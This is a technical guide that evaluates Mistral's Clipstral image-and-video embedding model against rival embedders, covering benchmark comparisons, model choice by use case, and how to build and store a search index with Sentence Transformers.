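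Clipstral's main strength may be its consistency. The mean of its four group scores is 70.1%. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B is not in the published top five for image classification, so it must have scored below SigLIP2-g's 78.4% there. Even with 78.4% in that group and the higher figure in every other group, its mean would be 68.9%. The same calculation gives PE-Core-G at most 68.3%. So no other model in this size range could have a higher mean, although the mean matters only to someone who needs all four abilities.

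A model often leads in retrieval but trails in classification, and a single average can hide most of this difference. *MIEB* found no method that was best in every category of task. Li and colleagues saw this trade-off while training their 2B model. In one stage, they trained it to imitate a reranker's scores, which raised its image retrieval score on MMEB-V2 from 72.4% to 78.8% but lowered its image classification score from 71.2% to 61.8%. They then merged the weights from before and after that stage, which gave 74.8% for retrieval and 70.3% for classification.

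The claim also depends on which models Mistral left out. According to Elastic's *0.35% trained, 100% competitive*, the open-weight model jina-embeddings-v5-omni is the best one under 2 billion parameters that handles text, images, video and audio. Mistral didn't include it among the 14 rivals. Clipstral doesn't take audio, so both companies' claims could be true, and either model could be better on photos and video. Mistral also left out RzenEmbed, another open model. Li and colleagues measured its 2B version at 74.5% in image retrieval on MMEB-V2, 0.3 points below their own 2B model. It was 7.3 points behind in video retrieval, so it looks like a serious competitor only for still images.

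Finally, all four groups test tasks that Clipstral was built for. In MMEB-V2, 24 of the 78 datasets consist of page images such as scans and slides, and the benchmark also includes question answering. Qwen3-VL-Embedding can handle both, but Mistral's comparison leaves them out.

### Accuracy against size

Mistral also says that Clipstral "pushes the Pareto frontier" of accuracy against model size. A model is on this frontier if every more accurate model is larger and every smaller model is less accurate.

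The image retrieval scores make this concrete. The table uses the higher figure for models that have two.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Image retrieval | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 0.44 | 75.8% | Yes, as the smallest model |
| Clipstral | 1.24 | 80.2% | Yes |
| C-RADIOv4-H | 1.37 | 75.6% | No, Clipstral is smaller and better |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 2.13 | 77.5% | No, Clipstral is smaller and better |
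| MetaCLIP 2-bigG | 3.63 | 75.5% | No, Clipstral is smaller and better |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 8.14 | Above 80.2% | Yes |

Without Clipstral, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B would be on the frontier as the smallest model to reach 77.5%. Clipstral pushes the frontier by scoring higher with 42% fewer parameters. It also replaces Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B on the frontier for video retrieval, which again runs from EmbeddingGemma 2 through Clipstral to the larger Qwen model.

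In image classification, Clipstral is on the frontier by a much smaller margin. PE-Core-L scores 78.8% with 0.67 billion parameters. Clipstral has 85% more parameters and scores 79.2%, or four more correct images in every 1,000. A slightly different choice of benchmarks could reverse that order, and Clipstral would then no longer be on the frontier. PE-Core-G has about twice as many parameters as Clipstral and classifies 24 more images in every 1,000 correctly.

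In video classification, Clipstral is clearly on the frontier of size and accuracy. The best smaller model, PE-Core-L, scores 4.5 points lower. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B is larger than Clipstral, so it is on the frontier only if it is also more accurate. That again depends on the instructions, with which it scores either 57.8%, slightly above Clipstral, or 54.7%, below it.

A model's parameter count predicts its memory use well but its speed poorly. Indexing a photo archive uses only Clipstral's vision transformer, a third of the model, so the job takes less computation than the model's total size suggests.

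### Resolution, long descriptions and speed

Mistral also says Clipstral handles large images and long descriptions well and has low latency (it takes little time per input). The group scores aren't enough to confirm any of these claims.

For **image resolution**, the best-setting rule hides how a rival's score changes with image size. If a rival scores 75% on small images and 60% on large ones, the comparison uses only the 75%. A test of native resolution has to run the same images through each model at several sizes and compare how the scores change. The images also have to contain small details that the captions mention. Extra pixels hardly help any model match a photo of one large dog to the caption "a dog", so steady scores on such photos would be little evidence of how well a model finds a small logo in a street scene.

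How much a good result on **long descriptions** means depends on which models Clipstral is compared with. Some encoders cut off long texts, and Clipstral can beat them without being any better at the part they process. Qwen3-VL-Embedding is a more informative comparison because, according to Li and colleagues, it accepts up to 32,768 tokens. Long captions also contain more clues than short ones, so a higher score on paragraphs than on single sentences wouldn't mean that a model handles long text better.

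Speed depends on the graphics processor, the batch size and, above all, the image size. A fair plot of accuracy against latency therefore has to measure both at the same settings. Shrinking every photo to 224 pixels saves time, but accuracy may not reach 80.2%.

Indexing and answering typed queries also need separate speed tests, because they use different encoders. Clipstral's text encoder alone is larger than all of EmbeddingGemma 2 or PE-Core-L, so those models may well answer queries faster. An ordinary graphics processor should still handle a single query quickly, because queries are short. The difference would be more noticeable on a busy service or a machine without a graphics processor.

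### Languages

Clipstral averages 59.7% R@1 across the 36 languages of Crossmodal-3600 (XM3600), a set of 3,600 captioned photos, against 56.6% for MetaCLIP 2. These figures come from *Mistral Clipstral* (Schock, 2026), which is based only on Mistral's announcement, so they aren't a separate measurement.

Cornelißen reports that Clipstral has similar scores in English and the other languages on the multilingual test. Its image retrieval score there, 80.2%, is 20 points below its score on the English test, which uses different photos and captions. The gap must therefore come mostly from the test. People who caption a photo independently often write something general, such as "a street with cars", which fits several other photos in the set equally well.

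The model could still perform poorly in some of the 36 languages. If it scored 65% in 30 of them and 33% in the other six, its average would also be about 59.7%. Cornelißen notes that Mistral gives no separate figure for German, so a German company would have to measure the model's performance in German itself. The same goes for any language outside the 36.

Comparisons with older models on XM3600 also need care. Clipstral's 59.7% can't be compared directly with the 81.4% that Koukounas and colleagues list for jina-clip-v2. Their figure is recall at 5, which counts a search as successful if the right photo is anywhere in the first five results, and it covers only searches from text to image. A model that ranks the right photo first in 60% of searches could easily have it in the first five in 80%.

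### Proprietary models

Mistral's comparison includes only open-weight models. Cornelißen points out that it leaves out commercial services such as Google's Gemini Embedding. This matters only to companies that can send their pictures to an outside server, for which those services are some of the strongest alternatives.

MMEB-V2 gives an indirect idea of how Clipstral might perform. In January 2026, Li and colleagues published scores for their own models and for Seed-1.6-embedding-1215, a closed model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

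| Model | Image retrieval | Image classification | Video retrieval | Video classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 74.8% | 70.3% | 53.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 80.2% | 74.2% | 58.7% | 78.4% |
| Seed-1.6-embedding-1215 | 79.3% | 75.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with Mistral's. The 8B model and Clipstral both score 80.2% in image retrieval, but on different datasets. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scores 71.9% in video classification here but at most 57.8% in Mistral's tests.

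Both sets of results include the 2B model, so Seed and Clipstral can be compared by their leads over it. Seed beats it by 4.5 points in image retrieval and 5.2 in video retrieval, while Clipstral beats it by 2.7 and 2.1 in Mistral's tests. In video classification, Seed is 13.3 points ahead of the 2B model and Clipstral is 0.8 behind. This suggests that the best closed models were already ahead of Clipstral almost a year before its release, most clearly in video classification. The evidence is weak because the size of a lead often changes from one collection of datasets to another. Anyone with access to both models could easily test them directly.

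### Replication

On the day of the release, Schock found no measurements from outside Mistral, and neither did Cornelißen on 2 December. That is unsurprising so soon after a release and doesn't suggest that Mistral's numbers are wrong. Companies that publish weights also have a reason to report accurate numbers, since anyone can download the model and check them.

Repeating the comparison requires the list of 37 benchmarks, the resolution and transform for each model, the wording of the class descriptions, and the instructions for Qwen3-VL-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma 2. Changing any of these could move a score by a point or more. Clipstral's retrieval lead of two to three points over the 2B Qwen model might remain after such changes. The 0.1-point lead over MetaCLIP 2-bigG in image classification and the 0.8-point deficit in video classification are too small to rely on.

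Repeating the same tests would expose mistakes and unfair settings, but it wouldn't show whether a model had trained on similar data. Li and colleagues say they used curated public datasets in training. Many public benchmarks come with a training portion, and a model trained on it has an advantage on the test portion. Mistral's comparison understates Clipstral's lead if only Qwen's models had this advantage, and overstates it if only Clipstral did.

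Tests that Mistral didn't choose would help with both problems. *MIEB* has 130 tasks in 38 languages, and some of them cover abilities missing from Mistral's four groups. One kind tests whether a model can distinguish "A man on a bicycle riding next to a train" from a caption in which the man is on the train and next to the bicycle. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that mainly recognizes objects will give them almost the same score. Such a model can still do well on R@1 if the collection has only one photo with a man, a bicycle and a train.

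## Choosing between Clipstral and other embedding models

Clipstral is a sensible first choice for searching ordinary photos and short clips with a sentence or another picture. Cornelißen suggests using it for product photos, media libraries, design teams' image databases and quality-control videos. He also reports that the model card excludes scanned documents, images with a lot of text, and program code. The software doesn't warn users about these exclusions. It converts a scanned invoice into 1,024 numbers, as it does for a photo, and the search results may look plausible.

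### A photo and a text in one query

Suppose a customer photographs a denim jacket and types "this jacket, but in red". A dual encoder such as Clipstral processes the photo and the text separately, and averaging their vectors is only a rough substitute for a combined query.

A vision-language model embedder such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding puts the vectors for the photo's patches and the words into one sequence. Its layers apply attention to the whole sequence, so the network can combine the cut and collar in the photo with the colour in the text. It outputs a single vector, which should lie near the vectors for photos of similar red jackets.

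Many of these embedders began as text generators, in which each token receives information only from the tokens before it. The regions of the jacket photo therefore can't use words that come after it. The last token receives information from the whole input, so Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small* uses that token's vector as the embedding. *OmniEVIE* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a Tencent model that lifts the restriction in some of its layers, so the photo's regions can use later words too.

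Someone searching with a photo of a red car in the snow might want that car or other snowy scenes, and Clipstral gives the photo the same vector either way. OmniEVIE-4B, the model Wang and colleagues released, has separate instructions for different kinds of search, such as "Find an image of the same object or entity". The user adds the instruction to the query, so one set of stored vectors can serve several kinds of search.

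In tests on business collections, OmniEVIE-4B put the right item first in 90.4% of combined image-and-text searches, against 81.2% for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. But Wang and colleagues didn't test a dual encoder with averaged vectors, so their results don't show how much accuracy a shop would lose by staying with Clipstral.

Vision-language model embedders need more computing power than Clipstral because they run each photo through a language model as well as a vision encoder. Clipstral processes a photo with only its 409-million-parameter vision transformer. Hugging Face recommends a graphics processor with at least about 8 gigabytes of memory for 2-billion-parameter vision-language embedders and about 20 for the 8-billion versions. These embedders are extremely slow without a graphics processor, and Hugging Face recommends CLIP-type models in that case.

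A shop can't keep Clipstral for its catalogue and use Qwen's model only for the combined queries, because the two models' vectors aren't comparable. It would have to process the whole catalogue with Qwen's model, even if only one search in fifty combines a photo with text. If the product database already records colours, the shop can avoid this for "the same, but in red" by searching with the photo alone and showing only the red results. This won't help with "the same, but with a wider collar", because collar width probably isn't a database field.

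### Scanned documents and other images full of text

For plain printed text, it is often simplest to extract the words with text-recognition software and search them with a text embedding model. This works less well for tables, charts and forms, where the layout carries part of the meaning, such as which row and column headings apply to a number in a financial table.

Some models therefore embed an image of the whole page. Qwen3-VL-Embedding stores one vector per page, which keeps the index compact, as *EVIE* (2026), a report on another document search model, notes. OmniEVIE-4B stores up to 128 smaller vectors per page, each for a group of similar patches. The query also keeps a separate vector for each of its tokens. The search software compares every query vector with every page vector, keeps the best match for each query vector, and adds up those matches:

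score = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ is a query vector, *v*ⱼ is a page vector and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that part of the query. This method is called late interaction because it compares the query and the page only after the model has processed each separately. An operator can still compute the page vectors in advance.

Take the query "Denmark contracts" and a page with a table of contracts by country. With invented similarities and equal weights of 1, the calculation looks like this:

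| Query word | Page title | Row for Denmark | "Contracts" column heading | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| contracts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The page scores 0.9 for "Denmark" and 0.8 for "contracts", for a total of 1.7. A page about French contracts might also get 0.8 for "contracts" but only 0.3 for "Denmark", for a total of 1.1. A single vector blends the title, all the rows and all the headings, so one row has little influence on it.

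Storing a vector for every patch would take too much space. At full length, the vectors for an average page in Wang and colleagues' test fill about 4 megabytes. OmniEVIE-4B therefore groups similar patches and stores one vector of 64 one-byte numbers per group, or 8,192 bytes for 128 groups. An average vector for the whole page adds 256 bytes, and a copy of the group vectors that keeps only the sign of each number adds 1,024, for a total of 9,472 bytes. That is still more than four times the size of Clipstral's single vector, which takes 2,048 bytes at two bytes per number.

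The extra copies speed up the search. The software first compares the query with the average vector of every page and keeps the best 5,000 pages. It uses the signs to narrow these to 1,000 and computes the full score only for those. On a million records, this takes 54 milliseconds on a single processor thread, compared with almost 13 seconds for computing every full score. The 54 milliseconds don't include the time the 4.5-billion-parameter model takes to process the query. The operator needs search software that supports this procedure, and many simpler systems are built for one vector per item.

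The additional vectors seem to improve search results. On ViDoRe V3, a benchmark of searches in page images, OmniEVIE-4B scores 63.0 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B scores 59.0. The measure is nDCG@10, which is higher when more relevant pages appear among the first ten results and when they rank nearer the top. The two models were also trained differently, so the number of vectors may explain only part of the gap. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by cutting OmniEVIE-4B's maximum from 128 vectors per page to 32, which lowered its score from 63.0 to 61.2.

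On other material, the method can make little or no difference. Across 36 image tasks in the MMEB-V2 benchmark, OmniEVIE-4B scores two points lower than the 8B Qwen model, which uses a single vector. Someone who searches ordinary photos therefore has little reason to accept the larger index.

### NeoMME: one network for pages and text

A third design uses a single transformer for images and text instead of separate vision and language networks. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes two such models from H Company, a French AI firm, with 260 million and 800 million parameters. Small input layers turn words and patches of 32 by 32 pixels into vectors of the same length, and every layer of the transformer processes both.

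Lac and Wu trained this network from scratch. For images, they hid some words in the accompanying text, such as a transcript of a page, and had the network predict them from the remaining words and the image. This rewarded it for recognizing printed text. They then fine-tuned it to match typed queries with pages, using both single vectors and late interaction.

NeoMME's 260-million-parameter version scored 52.3 on ViDoRe v3, more than any other model below 800 million parameters in its team's comparison. ColQwen2.5, a document model with 3.75 billion parameters, scored 52.4, and NeoMME's larger version scored 55.6. Wang and colleagues reported a much higher score of 63.0 for OmniEVIE-4B, but the two teams may have averaged scores across languages differently.

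NeoMME is attractive for a company that only needs to search documents and has modest hardware. Its small version processes about 51 pages of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels per second on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. Compression shrinks its vectors from 1.5 megabytes per page to 39 kilobytes with less than 1% loss of search quality, or to 6 kilobytes with a loss of about 5%. Both versions have an Apache 2.0 licence.

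However, page images need high resolution. Limiting the longest side to 1,024 pixels instead of 2,048 reduced search quality by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and benchmark. At 768 pixels, the loss was 12% to 36%.

NeoMME would be a poor replacement for Clipstral on photos. Lac and Wu tested the small model's image vectors on ten photo classification tasks, with 16 labelled examples per class and no further training of the network, and the average accuracy was 13.2%. They had expected weak results because nothing in the training required the network to summarize a whole photo. Fine-tuning on a particular task helps a lot, with 77.1% accuracy on a test of food photos, but it requires labelled data.

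In Lac and Wu's text search results, their small NeoMME model scores 18 points higher with late interaction than with single vectors. That gap probably has more to do with NeoMME's weak single vectors than with late interaction in general. Two specialist text models in the same results, each with 149 million parameters, differ by only one point. LateOn uses late interaction and scores 57.2, while DenseOn uses single vectors and scores 56.2.

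### Program code

A developer might search for "where do we retry failed payments?" when the function that does this may be called "requeue_tx" and share no words with the question. A model can learn such matches from pairs of questions and code, but photo captions help little.

Mistral's product for embedding code is Codestral Embed, which has no downloadable weights. VentureBeat's *Mistral launches new code embedding model that outperforms OpenAI and Cohere* names Qodo-Embed-1-1.5B as an open-source competitor. That article is from 2025, so there may be newer models to consider before building on Qodo-Embed-1-1.5B.

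### Speech and other sounds

Speech-recognition software can produce a timestamped transcript of a video, so people can find what someone says with a text search. Clipstral can handle the pictures separately. A transcript doesn't help people find sounds such as breaking glass or a particular style of music, so those searches need an embedding model with an audio encoder.

According to Elastic's *jina-embeddings-v5-omni*, Jina AI's small v5-omni model is a text embedding model with image and audio encoders attached. The image encoder is a version of SigLIP 2 taken from a Qwen model, and the audio encoder comes from Whisper, a speech-recognition system. The complete model has 1.66 billion parameters by Elastic's count, and operators who don't need audio can leave out that encoder, which reduces the total by about 650 million.

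Jina AI kept the text model's parameters fixed when it added the other inputs. Text vectors are therefore identical to those from the earlier text-only version, and a company that already uses that version can add pictures and sound without rebuilding its text index (Jina AI, *jina-embeddings-v5-omni*). The model can also combine a product description, a photo and a clip into one vector, so it is a candidate for the jacket query too. Its licence allows only non-commercial use, and companies have to contact Jina AI to use it commercially.

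NVIDIA's Omni-Embed-Nemotron-3B also embeds text, images, audio and video in one space. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) presents a smaller model, with 0.9 billion parameters, for the same four kinds of input.

Some searches depend on picture and sound together, for instance a dog barking while a door opens. Ovis-Embedding-Omni-3B suits these searches because it processes both in a shared transformer. Its developers started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts audio and video, and removed the part that generates speech, keeping the encoders and the central transformer. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that the model marks audio and video with matching times, so attention can link a sound to the frames that accompany it. Both the query and the stored item can be any mixture of text, images, video and audio.

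### Moments in long videos

Clipstral returns one vector per clip, so a search can identify a clip but not a moment within it. This is usually precise enough if an operator has cut the recording into ten-second clips, but if the clips are a minute long, someone still has to watch them to find the right moment.

OmniEVIE-4B keeps the frame times for each stored vector and can return a start and end time in seconds. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,083 searches on videos with labelled segments. The returned span overlapped the right segment in 94.3% of cases, compared with 44.9% for a random span of the same length. The average span was 28 seconds, or 18% of the video, which narrows the search but is too long to pinpoint a two-second event.

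A large vision-language model embedder isn't necessarily better at telling which event came first. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can distinguish a clip from the same clip played backwards. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B did so in 51.6% of cases, barely better than guessing, and OmniEVIE-4B in 75.6%. OmniEVIE was trained with reversed clips as wrong answers, which probably explains much of its lead and makes the test rather favourable to it.

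### Phones and other small devices

A phone that indexes its own photos needs both Clipstral's vision transformer and its text encoder, which together take up about 2.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, described in the technical report *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), has 0.44 billion parameters and needs about 0.9 gigabytes at the same precision. It was somewhat less accurate than Clipstral at finding images and videos in Mistral's tests, but it may be the better choice if Clipstral is too large to run on the phone.

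This matters only if the device does the processing. An app that sends queries to a server doesn't need an embedding model on the phone, and the server can run Clipstral.

### Open weights or a hosted service

Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings takes text, document pages, images, video and audio. Amazon launched it in October 2025 as a hosted service on its Bedrock cloud platform, so a customer can cover several of Clipstral's gaps without buying graphics processors, updating drivers or planning for busy days. For a small team with a few thousand pictures, the service may well cost less than the staff time needed to run a model.

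Hosted models can also be more accurate. *OmniRetriever* (2026), a report on an open 7-billion-parameter model for audio, video and text, found that Google's closed Gemini model beat the open model in all eight video search tests, by 5 to 15 points of R@1. The report attributes this to Gemini's larger training set. It didn't test Clipstral, so the gap between Gemini and Clipstral may differ.

Clipstral's modest hardware needs somewhat weaken the case for a hosted service. According to Cornelißen, Mistral considers a single NVIDIA H100 or H200 data-centre processor sufficient for indexing large collections. An operator can rent one for the initial indexing and then answer typed queries on a cheaper machine. Running the model in-house also keeps material such as photos of people or factory footage inside the company's network, which simplifies data protection.

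Willison argued in May 2025 that stored vectors keep their value only while their owner can compute new ones, and this is still the main argument against a closed service. If the service shuts down, the owner can still compare the old vectors with one another to find duplicates or similar photos in the archive.

How serious this is depends mostly on the size of the collection. An owner who still has the original files can process them again with another model. At the 51 pages per second that Lac and Wu measured for NeoMME, a million pages would take about five and a half hours on one graphics processor. A hundred million would take 23 days, and video usually takes much longer per item. The owner would also have to choose new similarity thresholds and retrain any classifiers built on the old vectors. Willison's objection is therefore minor for a small photo archive, but it could determine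 which model a broadcaster with decades of footage chooses.

Willison preferred a paid service for an open-weight model, which is convenient and lets customers switch to running the model themselves later if the licence permits their use. Jina AI's small v5-omni model can be downloaded or used as a service from Elastic, but a business would need a commercial licence to run the downloaded copy itself. Mistral offers no hosted version of Clipstral, but the model's Apache 2.0 licence would allow any cloud company to provide one, and customers could run the same weights themselves if that company stopped.

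### Which type of model suits which need

| Need | Suitable model type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and short clips, searched with a sentence or a picture | Dual encoder, such as Clipstral | It processes images cheaply and needs only the text encoder for typed queries |
| A photo plus a requested change | Vision-language model embedder, such as Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Attention can link the words to parts of the photo |
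| Tables, charts and forms | Model with many vectors per page, such as OmniEVIE-4B, or NeoMME on modest hardware | Separate vectors preserve details that one vector would blend together |
| Scans of plain text | Text recognition and a text embedding model | The words matter more than the layout |
| Program code | Code embedding model, such as Qodo-Embed-1-1.5B | It can match a question with code that uses different words |
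| Spoken words | Speech recognition and text search | A transcript contains the words and their times |
| Other sounds | Embedding model with an audio encoder, such as jina-embeddings-v5-omni or Ovis-Embedding-Omni-3B | Clipstral doesn't process sound |
| A moment in a long video | Model that stores times with its vectors, such as OmniEVIE-4B | It returns a time span as well as the video |
| Search on a phone | Small multimodal model, such as EmbeddingGemma 2 | It needs much less memory |
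| No staff or hardware to run a model | Hosted service, such as Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings | The provider runs and maintains it |
| A large archive that has to stay searchable for many years | Open-weight model with a licence that permits the intended use | The owner can keep computing compatible vectors |

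## Building an image and video search index

A Clipstral search index contains one vector per photo or video clip and a list of the files the vectors belong to. A short Python program can build it. The main choice for photos is image size, and video also requires choosing clip length and start times.

### Loading the model

Mistral's Hugging Face page has instructions for loading Clipstral with two Python libraries, Transformers and Sentence Transformers. Sentence Transformers is easier to use for search because it returns finished vectors and can compare them. Transformers gives programmers more control over the network but leaves them more work. Its general feature-extraction tool often returns one vector per token, so programmers should check that each photo produces a single vector of 1,024 numbers.

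Images and video need extra components, which this command installs along with Sentence Transformers:

```
pip install -U "sentence-transformers[image,video]"
```

The instructions for both libraries use `trust_remote_code=True` to load Clipstral, which lets the library download and run Python files from the model's repository. Transformers includes the code for many common models, but Clipstral's code is in that repository with the weights.

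The downloaded code has the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so it could read private files, copy passwords or send data to another server. Nothing suggests that Mistral's code does so, but the user has to trust Mistral and the security of its Hugging Face account. The weights are less of a concern because they are in the Safetensors format, which stores numbers and no executable code.

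Cornelißen notes that the code can change with every update, and advises readers to review it and pin a version. Otherwise, the library looks for the newest one, so a server that restarts could run code that nobody at the company has read. The `revision` setting pins the version. It accepts a label such as "v1.0", which is the example on the page for another embedding model, MBZUAI's *Omni Embed Mini 0.9B*. It also accepts a commit ID, which identifies one exact state of the repository. The commit ID is safer because a repository's owner can move a label to different files.

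The reviewer should look for network connections, access to files outside the model's folder and commands that start other programs, but doesn't need to follow the mathematics. The reviewer should also check whether the configuration loads code from a second repository, because `revision` doesn't pin that code. After the download, the operator can run the model in a container without internet access.

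Pinning the code also keeps the index consistent. If an update changed how the code resizes images or picks video frames, new vectors would no longer quite match the old ones, and no error would appear.

### Embedding and searching a photo archive

This program embeds a folder of photos and then searches it:

```python
from pathlib import Path
import numpy as np
from PIL import Image, ImageOps
from sentence_transformers import SentenceTransformer

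clipstral = SentenceTransformer(
    "mistralai/Mistral-Multimodal-Embed-1B",
    revision="COMMIT_ID",  # the version you have reviewed
    trust_remote_code=True,
)

def load(path):
    photo = ImageOps.exif_transpose(Image.open(path)).convert("RGB")
    photo.thumbnail((1000, 1000))
    return photo

# Embed the collection once
files = sorted(Path("archive").glob("*.jpg"))
parts = []
for start in range(0, len(files), 64):
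    batch = [load(f) for f in files[start:start + 64]]
    parts.append(clipstral.encode_document(batch, normalize_embeddings=True))
vectors = np.concatenate(parts)
np.save("vectors.npy", vectors)
Path("files.txt").write_text("\n".join(map(str, files)))

# Search it
query = clipstral.encode_query("a dog on a beach", normalize_embeddings=True)
scores = vectors @ query
for i in np.argsort(-scores)[:10]:
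    print(f"{scores[i]:.2f}", files[i])
```

It uses the library's general interface. Where Clipstral's model card gives different instructions, those take precedence.

The `load` function rotates photos that a phone saved sideways and shrinks every photo to at most 1,000 pixels on its longer side, keeping the proportions. The loop sends 64 photos at a time to the model, because a graphics processor is most efficient when it handles many at once. If the processor runs out of memory, a smaller batch or smaller photos will help.

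`normalize_embeddings=True` scales each vector to length 1, so the multiplication in the search part gives cosine similarities directly. The program saves the vectors and file names in the same order, which must not change afterward. Recording the image size and model version is also useful, since photos added later should be processed the same way.

For search, Hugging Face's *Multimodal Embedding & Reranker Models with Sentence Transformers* recommends `encode_document` for stored items and `encode_query` for queries. Some models need different instructions for stored items and queries, and these functions add them automatically. For models without such instructions, both functions work the same as `encode`.

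The library also accepts file paths in place of opened images, but a path is also text, so if Clipstral's code failed to recognize it as an image, it would embed the words "archive/dog.jpg" instead of the photo. The search might still seem to work if the file names were descriptive. The program avoids this problem by opening the photos first.

A reranker such as Qwen3-VL-Reranker-2B, which accepts text, images and video, can improve the order of the top results. It works from the original files rather than the stored vectors, so it doesn't have to share Clipstral's embedding space.

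### Hardware

Cornelißen reports that, according to Mistral, one NVIDIA H100 or H200 is enough to index large collections, and the model also runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), though much more slowly. The model is a 2.5-gigabyte download and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a much smaller graphics card should also work with smaller batches.

A rough calculation shows how much the processor matters. If Clipstral uses 14-pixel patches and its vision transformer has about the same shape as SigLIP 2's, processing a photo of 1,000 by 750 pixels takes about 5 trillion arithmetic operations. The speeds in the table are assumptions about what each processor achieves in practice.

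| Processor | Operations per second | Photos per second | 5,000 photos | 1 million photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre graphics processor | 300 trillion | 60 | 1.4 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Server CPU | 1 trillion | 0.2 | 7 hours | 58 days |

A CPU is therefore fine for a small archive that can be indexed overnight, but not for a million photos. These figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three, so it makes sense to time 1,000 photos before renting hardware. Opening and shrinking the photos also takes time. If one CPU core takes a tenth of a second per 12-megapixel photo, supplying 60 photos per second requires six cores.

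Typed queries take much less compute. A ten-token query takes about 16 billion operations, so a CPU should embed it in a few hundredths of a second.

### Is there a hosted version?

Reports differ on whether Mistral also offers Clipstral through an API. Schock wrote on the day of the release that API documentation exists and that Mistral gives no prices. Cornelißen wrote two days later that there is no API and that Mistral's price list has only the two older embedding models.

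Cornelißen is probably right, because he checked the price list, while Schock had only the announcement. The announcement offers the weights and inference code for download, and Schock may have mistaken instructions for that code for documentation of a hosted service. Mistral could soon add a hosted version, and anyone who wants one can check its documentation and price list. The documentation has a page for Mistral Embed with its price per million tokens and a similar page for Codestral Embed, so a hosted Clipstral should get one too.

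### Storage and shorter vectors

A vector of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes 4,096 bytes, so a million vectors take 4.1 gigabytes. Storing the numbers less precisely saves space:

| Bytes per number | One vector | 1 million vectors | 100 million vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,096 bytes | 4.1 GB | 410 GB |
| 2 | 2,048 bytes | 2.0 GB | 205 GB |
| 1 | 1,024 bytes | 1.0 GB | 102 GB |
| ⅛ (one bit) | 128 bytes | 0.13 GB | 13 GB |

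Two bytes per number is a good default. The rounding typically changes a cosine similarity by much less than 0.001, so it can only swap results that were nearly tied. One byte often works well too but needs testing. One bit keeps only the sign of each number, which is enough for a first selection that the system then re-sorts with more precise vectors.

Another way to save space is to store fewer numbers per vector. Mistral designed Codestral Embed for this. Its numbers are ordered by relevance, so a customer can keep only the first 256 or 512, and quality falls gradually as more are dropped. A model needs special training for this, which Clipstral may not have had.

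If information is spread evenly over the 1,024 numbers in a Clipstral embedding, keeping only the first 256 adds a random error of about 0.05 to each cosine similarity, by a rough statistical estimate. That wouldn't hide a difference like the one between 0.51 and 0.20 in Hugging Face's car example. But in a large archive, the top results may differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, and their order would become largely random. Storing each number in one byte instead of four saves the same amount of space and usually reduces accuracy less. Anyone who still wants shorter vectors has to cut the stored and query vectors in the same way, scale them to length 1 again and compare the results with those from the full vectors.

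### Exact and approximate search

The program above does an exact search, which compares the query with every stored vector. Hugging Face considers this workable as long as the vectors fit in memory. A million vectors take up 4.1 gigabytes, which a server that reads 100 gigabytes of memory per second can scan in about 40 milliseconds. With 100 million vectors, the same server would need 410 gigabytes of memory and about four seconds per query.

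Approximate search saves time by skipping most of the comparisons. One method sorts the vectors into clusters in advance. Suppose a million vectors form 1,000 clusters of 1,000 each. The software compares a query with the stored centre of each cluster, then searches only the 20 nearest clusters. That takes 21,000 comparisons, about 48 times fewer than an exact search. Another common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query.

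Either method can miss the best match. In the cluster example, the right photo may be just inside the 21st cluster. Searching 50 clusters would find it but take more than twice as long. To choose a setting, the operator can run a few hundred queries through both exact and approximate search and count how many of the exact search's top ten results the approximate search also returns. This measures only the index, so it won't reveal cases where Clipstral gives the right photo such a bad score that even an exact search misses it.

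If users will search by typing sentences, the test queries should be typed sentences too. The clusters consist of image vectors, and because of the modality gap, a text vector may be about equally far from many clusters. An index that finds nearly every neighbour of a photo can therefore miss more neighbours when the query is a sentence.

Large video collections can benefit from combining several kinds of index. *Craw* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts videos into segments by content and combines a cluster index with an inverted index, which lists where each term occurs, like the index of a book. In the paper's tests, it answered queries up to about 100 times faster than the best earlier system. Those tests compared it with other video query systems, so they don't show that Clipstral users would get the same gain over an exact vector search.

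For most collections under a few million items, exact search is better because it has no settings to tune and never misses a neighbour.

### Cutting video into windows

As Cornelißen notes, the operator has to split any recording longer than about a minute, the maximum length of Clipstral's training videos. The software may well accept a two-hour film whole, but the 16 frames it samples would be seven and a half minutes apart.

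Sixteen frames can miss short events even in a one-minute clip. If each frame represents an equal share of the clip, the frames are 3.75 seconds apart, and a two-second event has a 47% chance of falling between two of them. If the first and last frames are at the very ends of the clip, the gap is 4 seconds. The spacing depends on the inference code, so whoever reviews that code should also check whether the frames are evenly spaced.

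The table shows what different window lengths mean for 100 hours of footage, or 360,000 seconds.

| Window | Time between frames | Frames that show a two-second event | Vectors | Storage at 4 bytes per number | Frames to process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 0 or 1 | 6,000 | 25 MB | 96,000 |
| 10 seconds | 0.625 seconds | 3 or 4 | 36,000 | 147 MB | 576,000 |
| 2 seconds | 0.125 seconds | 16, usually split between two windows | 180,000 | 737 MB | 2.88 million |

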